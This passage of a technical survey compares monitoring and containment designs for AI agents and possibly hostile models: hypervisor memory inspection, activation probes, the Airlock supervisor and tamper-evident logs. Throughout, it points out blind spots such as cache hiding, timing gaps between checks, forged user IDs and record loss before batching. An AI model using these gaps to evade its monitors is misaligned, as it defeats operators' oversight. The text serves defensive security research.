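Suppose the private connection carries 20 GB per second, an invented figure. Reading 10 MB would take half a millisecond, so 100 reads a second would stop the model core for 5% of the time. Reading 64 GB would stop it for 3.2 seconds. If several model cores share the memory, the hypervisor has to stop them all, or some of the data may change during the read.

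The model can also change something and restore it between two stops. Polling a virtual machine has the same weakness. A watchpoint can catch such a change, but only if the operator knows which location to watch.

### Copilot reads memory without stopping the processor

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) put a monitor on an expansion card with its own small processor. The card read the computer's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device transfer data without involving the main processor. It sent its reports to a laptop over a separate cable, so an intruder who controlled the computer's kernel couldn't intercept them.

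Copilot hashed the kernel's code, the code of loaded kernel modules, and the system-call table, and compared the results with hashes from when the machine was believed to be clean. It checked every 30 seconds and detected all 12 publicly known rootkits in the test. A person then had to decide whether a change came from an intruder or from an administrator who had loaded a driver. Copilot did not check the many other tables of function addresses in Linux that a rootkit could change.

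The card slowed the computer by competing with it for access to memory, and probably also for the bus that connected the expansion cards. Petroni and colleagues measured the effect on a web server with 90 simulated clients:

| Interval between checks | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous checking) | 13.52% |

These results fit a simple model in which each check takes about 2 seconds and the server loses 13.52% of its throughput during that time. If T is the number of seconds between the end of one check and the start of the next, then

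average loss = 13.52% × 2 / (2 + T).

The formula gives 0.85%, 1.59% and 3.86% for the three intervals. If the formula is right, even continuous checking examined each part of the kernel only about once every 2 seconds.

Copilot couldn't pause the processor or read its registers, so it could never guarantee that malicious code had not run. Like Livewire, it might also read the process list in the middle of an update. Guillotine's pauses would help with both problems. But Copilot's overhead was less than 1% because it checked rarely, didn't pause the processor, and checked only data that seldom changes, so that figure is little help in estimating the overhead of repeatedly stopping a model.

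### Vigilare watches every write on the bus

Vigilare, first published in 2012, monitors the bus between the processor and memory. *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) describes several prototypes, in which a circuit called the Snooper picks out relevant traffic and a separate small computer, the Verifier, examines it. The bus in the first prototype could carry a 4-byte address and 4 bytes of data in every clock cycle, more than the Verifier's processor could handle. The Snooper therefore had to filter the traffic, and the first prototypes concentrated on parts of the kernel that should never change.

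Moon compared this with a monitor that ran on the same kind of hardware and took periodic snapshots, as Copilot did. A special circuit cut the time to hash a snapshot from about 5 seconds to 1.3 milliseconds. The test attack, which Moon ran 500 times, changed the system-call table and restored it after a set time.

| Monitor | Average loss of memory bandwidth | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots about 1 second apart | 0.5% | About half of those lasting 500 ms, at most 5% of those under 50 ms |
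| Snapshots 50 ms apart | 17.5% | All those lasting more than 50 ms |
| Watching the bus | None discernible | All |

The snapshot results agree with the polling formula d/T from the previous section. Each snapshot also used some of the computer's memory bandwidth, while the Snooper had its own connection to the bus and used none.

Another prototype sat between the bus and the memory and could block a write before it took effect. It held each write for one clock cycle, while the memory took about 12 cycles. It could also check one write while the memory was handling the previous one, so Moon again measured no discernible slowdown. This is the hardware equivalent of an inline check. Guillotine has no such check for ordinary computation, although a designer could add a similar circuit between the model cores and their memory.

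The comparison used about 1 MB of protected kernel memory and a simple embedded processor that wrote every change straight through to memory. Many processors keep changed data in a cache and write it to memory later, and an attack that stays in the cache doesn't appear on the bus. Guillotine could have a similar blind spot, because the hypervisor's private connection leads to the model's memory while the newest data may still be in the stopped core's cache. The hypervisor would have to make the core write that data back before inspecting memory, because clearing the cache without writing it back could destroy the evidence.

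Vigilare's rule for kernel code is simple because any change is suspicious. For data that changes legitimately, Moon needed more specific rules, such as a list of valid addresses for the functions that handle files. Nobody has a comparable list of valid values for the numbers inside a language model, which change with every token (a word or part of a word) it processes.

### Most of the model runs on graphics processors

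According to Mickens and colleagues, hypervisor cores could examine each step of a forward pass, the calculation that turns the model's input into its next token. Hypervisor cores can pause model cores and read their memory, but model cores are ordinary processor cores. Mickens and colleagues note that graphics processors (GPUs) typically do most of this calculation. The intermediate results are then in the GPU's memory, and the hypervisor needs a way to read them there.

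Guillotine treats the GPU as a device, so the model's software has to send each job through a hypervisor core. This gives the monitor better coverage than gVisor, where a program can pass commands to the GPU through shared memory without a system call. The hypervisor core could presumably also copy data from the GPU between jobs. But each job can contain its own program, and the restriction on new machine code covers only model cores, so the hypervisor would need a separate rule for code that runs on the GPU.

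How much this slows the model depends on the size of the jobs. In an invented example, the model takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token, its software sends the GPU 500 small jobs per token, and each job waits 5 microseconds for the hypervisor. The waits add 2.5 milliseconds per token, or 12.5%. In the earlier example of a 90-second task, the agent waits 60 seconds for the model, so the task would take 7.5 seconds longer, or 8.3%. Reducing the number of system calls in the agent's sandbox would not shorten this delay, because it occurs in the model's part of the task.

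The software could instead combine the 500 jobs into one. This would cut the wait to 5 microseconds per token, but the hypervisor could inspect the GPU only before and after the whole calculation. By the end, the GPU might have overwritten most of the intermediate results, unless the hypervisor required the combined job to save copies.

### What the numbers mean

With the right description of a kernel's records, a monitor can recover a file's name exactly from the bytes in memory. A model's activations come with no such description, so the hypervisor could copy thousands of them without error and still be unable to determine whether the model was processing a recipe or a plan for an attack.

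An activation probe is a small classifier that learns to make this distinction from labelled examples. At a chosen layer of the network, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, x. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results:

score = w · x + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A standard function converts the score into a probability, and the operator chooses the threshold for an alarm. Unlike a file name from a kernel record, the result is an estimate. It can be wrong even when the monitor has read every number correctly, especially if the text differs from the training examples.

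The calculation itself is tiny. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer performs roughly 70 billion multiplications to process a token, and a simple probe on one layer adds 8,192.

### Probes in deployed systems

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language models prompted to classify the same requests. The results informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

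| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed over several turns | Attacks missed inside a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because averaging hides a short attack. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt belong to the attack and score +5 each, while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The chosen probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and uses the highest result, so the attack still scores about +5.

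Using the highest score also makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, because they offer more chances for one. One variant that used the highest single-token score caught every attack in long prompts, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also helped, but it took 22 times the training resources.

Kramár and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods, with the probe deciding clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. The combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The error ranges are wide, so the margin is uncertain. They also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

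Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a similar arrangement at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, aimed mainly at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which used separate language models, increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. A stronger classifier that read each answer together with its prompt used about 50% more computation than those safeguards. In the newest system, a probe examines all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language model. This system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the stronger classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

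If the 23% figure also applied to the version Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison, the stronger classifier would add about 35% and the newest system just under 1%. The conversion is rough because the models and software had changed. The saving didn't obviously weaken the system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

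The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested examine the prompt, so they can stop a request before the model answers. Anthropic's system also checks the answer as the model produces it. This can reveal a harmful request that was hard to recognise from the prompt, but the user may already have received part of the answer before the system flags it.

### Probing a model that the operator doesn't trust

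Both companies tested probes against people trying to misuse a model. Guillotine is meant for a model that is itself trying to escape, and a probe trained on dangerous requests may not detect that. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes that look for conversations in which an error could seriously harm the user. Given one such conversation and one ordinary one, both chosen at random, the probes score the first higher more than 91% of the time on average. The paper leaves detecting a scheming model to future work.

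It also points out that the savings depend on getting the activations without extra computation. That is reasonable when the probe runs inside the software that serves the model, because the GPU has just calculated them. In Guillotine, part of that software runs on the model cores, where a hostile model might interfere with it. A monitor that didn't rely on that software would have to fetch the activations directly from the GPU.

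For the invented model, each token takes about 16 KB per layer at 2 bytes per number. A server processing 5,000 tokens a second would send the hypervisor 82 MB per second from one layer, which is manageable. With 80 layers, the total would be 6.6 GB per second, or 566 TB a day if the operator kept it all. Probing a few layers from outside is probably feasible, but the operator would have to discard most of the intermediate states that Mickens and colleagues want to log for later audits.

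## Airlock: a supervisor in a separate encrypted machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the host. An agent that takes over its own machine should then still be unable to change the policy or the log. Guillotine would need computers with special processor cores to achieve a similar separation, and unlike Airlock, it does not exist as a prototype with measurements.

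### OpenShell's agent, broker and supervisor

Airlock takes its supervisor from OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under a policy. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that runs inside every sandbox, starts the agent as a restricted child process, and sends the agent's network traffic through a proxy that checks each request. The agent and the supervisor share a kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose both.

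Red Hat tried two attacks on this kind of setup in July 2026. OpenShell alone blocked an attempt to send secrets to an outside server, but a kernel exploit compromised the host. A lightweight virtual machine alone stopped the exploit but let the secrets out. OpenShell inside a virtual machine stopped both attacks. That combination protects the host, but the supervisor still shares the virtual machine's kernel with the agent, so another exploit might succeed against the supervisor.

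The version of OpenShell in Airlock divides the work differently. A user gives the policy and credentials to a gateway, which starts a supervisor for each agent. The agent runs in the sandbox as a child of the broker, a small unprivileged process. The broker restricts the agent's file access with Landlock, traps its socket calls with seccomp and forwards them to the supervisor. The supervisor opens the connections it allows and relays their data. NVIDIA now advertises enforcement outside the agent process, where the model's output can't influence it. By default, though, the broker and the supervisor run in two containers on the same kernel.

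NVIDIA says OpenShell runs with minimal overhead on its Vera processors, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), which gives no figure.

### What the host can no longer read

Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which moves control of the second-stage page tables from the hypervisor to a small piece of trusted firmware. The host still supplies the memory and decides when each virtual processor runs, but the hardware stops it from reading the guest's private memory or registers.

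This rules out introspection from the host. Livewire could not rebuild the guest's process list, and DRAKVUF could not insert its breakpoints. In the Airlock prototype, the supervisor's machine also controls the network card directly, so the agent's packets bypass the host's software. The host can still measure processor time and may learn something from the timing of events.

The supervisor doesn't regain the host's lost view of the agent's machine. It can read only the 32 MB of memory that the two machines share to exchange file and network data, so it can't search Python's memory for the rows of the spreadsheet or look for a hidden process. Abdollahi and colleagues say they don't guarantee a complete trace of the agent's computation or knowledge of the intent behind a permitted action.

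Airlock accepts this loss of evidence because it assumes that the host may be malicious and may cooperate with the agent, for example after the agent has escaped to it. That assumption suits an operator who rents the computer or worries about escapes. An operator who trusts the host gives up useful evidence for protection that may matter less.

Some introspection would be possible inside the protected machine. Abdollahi and colleagues describe Hecate, which places a trusted hypervisor inside a confidential virtual machine, beneath an ordinary guest. The hypervisor can check the guest kernel's integrity without giving the host access. The monitor and the agent would then share one confidential machine, so their separation would depend on the inner hypervisor.

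A user also has to know that the host started the right software. The firmware can issue a signed report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of a machine's initial state. In Airlock, each machine's configuration identifies the other by its hash, and the firmware connects them only if both match. The firmware also prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. The attestation shows what software started, but an attacker may have taken over that software since.

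### A connection and a file cross the boundary

When `report.py` contacts the company's web server, the request takes the following path:

1. The broker traps Python's socket call and forwards it through the shared memory.
2. The supervisor compares the destination with the network policy.
3. If logging is on and the connection uses HTTPS, the supervisor's machine waits until a service outside the computer has stored a record of it.
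4. The supervisor opens the connection from its own machine and relays the data.

A hostile program could take over the agent's machine and remove the broker, but the machine has no other network device. The program could only send its own requests to the supervisor, which would check them against the same policy.

The agent never receives the real access key. The script's configuration file would contain a false key, which the supervisor replaces with the real one in requests that satisfy the policy for that destination. To do this over HTTPS, the supervisor has to handle the request in plain text, much as Sandlock's optional proxy does. Someone who stole the configuration file would not get the real key, but a compromised agent could still misuse it through permitted requests. A server might also reveal the key by repeating it in a reply.

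File requests follow a similar path. The agent's machine has no disk of its own, so the supervisor's machine provides its entire file system. When Python opens the spreadsheet, the agent's kernel sends a request to a policy engine in the supervisor's machine, which allows or refuses it. The engine also sets the permitted uses of the file when it is opened and stores them until the program closes the file. This check covers every process in the agent's machine, including the broker, whereas the broker's Landlock rules cover only the agent.

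Each request also includes the ID of the user who made it, and the policy can give users different rights. The agent's kernel supplies that ID, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could presumably label a request as coming from the machine's administrator, who may have more rights than the agent. The policy would then reliably block only requests that it denies to every user of that machine.

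Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that these checks could move to a data processing unit, a network device with its own processors. NVIDIA's Sentry places its monitor on such a unit. Help Net Security reports that in one of NVIDIA's designs, the unit sits between the agent and its model and can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its boundary. The unit can therefore monitor their exchange from separate hardware, but that position alone would not reveal which local files a command opens.

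### What caching keeps from the supervisor

Sending every read and write across the boundary would be slow, so Airlock lets the agent's kernel keep copies of file data and collect writes before passing them on. If `report.py` reads the same part of the spreadsheet ten times, the later reads can come from the local copy. The supervisor's machine may also receive only the last version of a line that the script changes ten times in quick succession.

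A program could use this to hide the spreadsheet's rows. It could write them to a temporary file, let another program read them from the cache and delete the file before the kernel passed the data on. The supervisor would receive the requests to create and delete the file but never its contents. A kernel controlled by an attacker could also give cached data to any program without sending a new request.

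Data piped between two local programs doesn't cross the boundary. Neither does the start of a process, though the kernel may need to fetch the program's file. AgentSight would record that the shell started Python, while Airlock's supervisor would have to guess this from file requests. An operator could run both and use AgentSight's more detailed record as long as the agent's kernel remained trustworthy.

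The log leaves out more detail to save time and space. It has a record for every creation, renaming and deletion, but combines the reads and writes on each open file into one record. The record for the spreadsheet can show that a program opened and read it, but not each individual read. Unpacking a large archive therefore produces fewer records, though creating each file still produces one.

### Signals, sockets and files

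After one machine puts a request in the shared memory, it has to notify the other. With an ordinary method called ivshmem, the sender exits to the host, which interrupts the receiver. In Airlock, the sender calls the trusted firmware, which delivers the interrupt without involving the host. Over 50,000 rounds, a signal and its reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds in Airlock, compared with 38.5 through the host.

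In the hypothetical 90-second task, 2 million such round trips would still add about 20 seconds, or 22%. Airlock avoids most of them because calls such as `getpid` stay in the agent's machine and many file operations use the cache.

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock's sockets with a local socket inside one confidential machine, and its files with a disk attached directly to the agent's machine.

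| Test | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| 64-byte message and echo | 30.9 µs instead of 35.3 |
| 256 KB message and echo | 374.5 µs instead of 171.8 |
| Bulk transfer through a socket | 51–70% lower throughput |
| Cached file reads | Within 1% |
| Direct file reads and writes | At most 14% overhead |
| 4 KB writes, each forced to disk | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |

Bulk transfers ran at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second. Even the slowest was faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card, so the card would probably limit the speed of a single large download, though moving the data would still take more processor time.

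The paper's abstract reports a loss of file performance under 15%, but that figure excludes the last row of the table. Databases often force data to disk so that a completed change survives a crash. Caching can't speed up these writes, because the program must wait for each one to cross to the supervisor's machine, reach the disk and be confirmed. A test suite that repeatedly saves small changes to a database could therefore slow down much more than the abstract suggests.

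For forced writes, median latency was 2.5 times the baseline, but throughput fell by only 35%. If each write waits for the previous one, that latency should cut throughput by about 60%. The slowest writes, which have little effect on a median, probably took up much of the time in both setups, and that would explain the smaller drop.

### Twelve tasks on a development board

The task test used the agent program OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol running in the cloud. Abdollahi and colleagues chose 12 tasks from a benchmark for personal agents, four for each type of local work, and ran each task six times with Airlock and six times with ordinary OpenShell. Local system time includes shell commands, file accesses and OpenClaw's own processing, but not time spent on the model or on remote tools such as web search.

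| Main type of work | Model steps | Local system time | Change per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 8.7 to 7.7 | 15.3 to 16.5 s (+8%) | +22% | 66.7 to 64.3 s (−4%) |
| Memory and computation | 10.3 to 10.5 | 14.7 to 19.6 s (+33%) | +31% | 86.0 to 95.8 s (+11%) |
| Network | 11.2 to 13.3 | 16.5 to 25.9 s (+57%) | +32% | 104.3 to 114.1 s (+9%) |
| All | 10.1 to 10.5 | 15.5 to 20.7 s (+33%) | +28% | 85.7 to 91.4 s (+7%) |

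Total task time rose by only 7% because model calls took over 70% of it in both setups. Local work took 5.2 seconds longer and remote tools 1.2 seconds longer, while model calls took 0.7 seconds less, for a net increase of 5.7 seconds. If model calls took 20 seconds instead of 66, the same 5.2 extra seconds of local work would lengthen the task by 13%.

The agent took different numbers of steps in the two setups. Disk tasks finished sooner with Airlock because the agent happened to need fewer steps, and network tasks look worse partly because it needed more. The change per step partly corrects for this, but the amount of local work in a step can vary. The paper reports mean task results without a measure of their spread and doesn't assess whether the agent's answers were correct.

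The 33% measures the effect of moving the supervisor to a second machine. It excludes any overhead from memory protection, because the baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine. The baseline machine had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory. With Airlock, the agent's machine had two processors and 2 GB, and the supervisor's machine had one processor and 1 GB. Some of the slowdown on memory-heavy tasks may come from the agent's smaller share rather than from communication between the machines.

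All these times come from a development board that emulates CCA in software, because nobody sold a processor with CCA when the researchers built the prototype. They expect lower overhead on real hardware, mainly because future processors could deliver device interrupts to the supervisor's machine without going through the host. But the board lacks CCA's hardware memory checks, so the measurements leave out the time those checks would take. A version for Intel or AMD processors would need further work and, according to the researchers, the manufacturers' cooperation.

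### Which records the agent waits for

A log should remain useful even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine. Each record in Airlock's log contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the match with the next. An attacker who has the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the supervisor's machine also sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Abdollahi and colleagues call this anchoring.

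This combines tamper evidence, which reveals changes to a log but may not preserve what an attacker deleted, with tamper-proofing, which prevents the changes. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) used trusted hardware to make an operating system's logs tamper-evident. Airlock's outside copy can also preserve the records themselves.

Each entry in Microsoft's service holds at most 8 KiB. If a batch of records is larger, the entry contains a hash of the whole batch, the records that fit and a count of the rest. At a hypothetical 200 bytes per record, about 40 would fit. An agent that created and deleted hundreds of files might push a revealing record out of the entry. If it later took over the supervisor's machine, it could delete the local copy, and an investigator would know only that some records were missing.

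Airlock divides its records by whether the agent could undo the action. A new HTTPS connection waits until the outside service has stored its record, which took 259 milliseconds on average. Tasks opened an average of 14.6 connections, mostly for model calls, so these waits would total about 3.8 seconds per task. Turning the log on raised Airlock's mean total time by 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, which is about 11% more than ordinary OpenShell.

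File accesses don't wait for the service to respond. The supervisor's machine queues a record of each one in 0.7 to 1.3 microseconds and sends the records in a batch every two seconds by default. The run with the most file activity made 236,000 requests and spent a total of 0.16 seconds on queueing. Waiting for a separate response to each request would have taken about 14 hours at the service's median response time of 213 milliseconds.

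In return, the last few seconds of file records could be lost if an attacker took over the supervisor's machine before it sent the next batch. Records of unencrypted web requests and server name lookups are also at risk, because Airlock records these without waiting too.

The agent program could reduce the delay by keeping its connection to the model open between steps. But the log records connections, not the requests within them, so a long-lived connection leaves one entry however much data the agent sends. Because new HTTPS connections wait for an outside service, the agent presumably couldn't open any, even to its model, if that service stopped answering.

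### HardLog makes other events wait

HardLog (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) also makes only some events wait, but sends its records to a separate device attached to the computer. The prototype device consists of a small development board and a solid-state drive, and cost about $120 to build. The device adds each record to the end of its log and deletes nothing without a signed command from an administrator, so an attacker who controls the computer can't remove earlier entries.

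Sending small messages to such a device is inefficient. A 512-byte block took 90.4 microseconds to send over USB, while a megabyte took 4.4 milliseconds, or about 2.2 microseconds per block. HardLog therefore sends records in batches, as eAudit does, except before a critical event, when the program has to wait until the device has received the event's record and everything still in the buffer.

Ahmad and colleagues counted 11 system calls as critical, including those that create processes, start programs or change permissions. Attackers often use such calls to gain control, so the evidence must be safe before the call goes ahead. Another 33 calls, including file reads and network connections, continue without waiting. Airlock makes network connections wait because its designers worry about actions that can't be undone, while HardLog's designers worry about an attacker who may be about to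 erase the log.

HardLog also limits how long an ordinary record can remain exposed. In the worst case, a record arrives just after the device has begun to receive a full buffer. It then has to wait for that transfer and for its own. If t is the time to send a full buffer and c is the time needed to free the processor and the connection, then

longest delay = 2t + c.

Sending a full 1 MB buffer took 5.9 milliseconds, and the longest delay in a stress test was under 15 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is short enough because the attacks they examined took hundreds of milliseconds. However, a prepared program making one call per microsecond could make 15,000 calls in 15 milliseconds.

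Across eight common programs, HardLog slowed execution by 6.3% (a geometric mean), compared with 9.5% for `auditd`, which never waits for records to reach safe storage. HardLog was faster because it makes fewer copies of the data when moving it out of the kernel. Redis slowed by 48%. It produced about 313,000 records a second but made fewer than 20 critical calls a second, so most of its delay must have come from creating and moving records.

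Coding agents start more programs than most of the software in that test. Suppose a task starts 5,000 programs and each start involves two critical calls. If the buffer is nearly empty each time and a transfer takes 90 microseconds, the 10,000 waits add up to 0.9 seconds. Airlock's outside service took 213 milliseconds to respond, so the same number of waits for it would take about 35 minutes. A local device makes it practical to protect the record of every program start before the program runs, though an intruder with physical access could remove the device.

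HardLog depends on the monitored kernel to create its records, so once an attacker controls that kernel, new entries may be false, though the device still protects the earlier ones. Airlock creates its records in the supervisor's machine, so they remain reliable after an attacker takes over the agent's kernel, provided the supervisor's machine is intact. Up to the takeover, HardLog's record is more detailed because it includes process starts and individual reads that Airlock's supervisor never receives.
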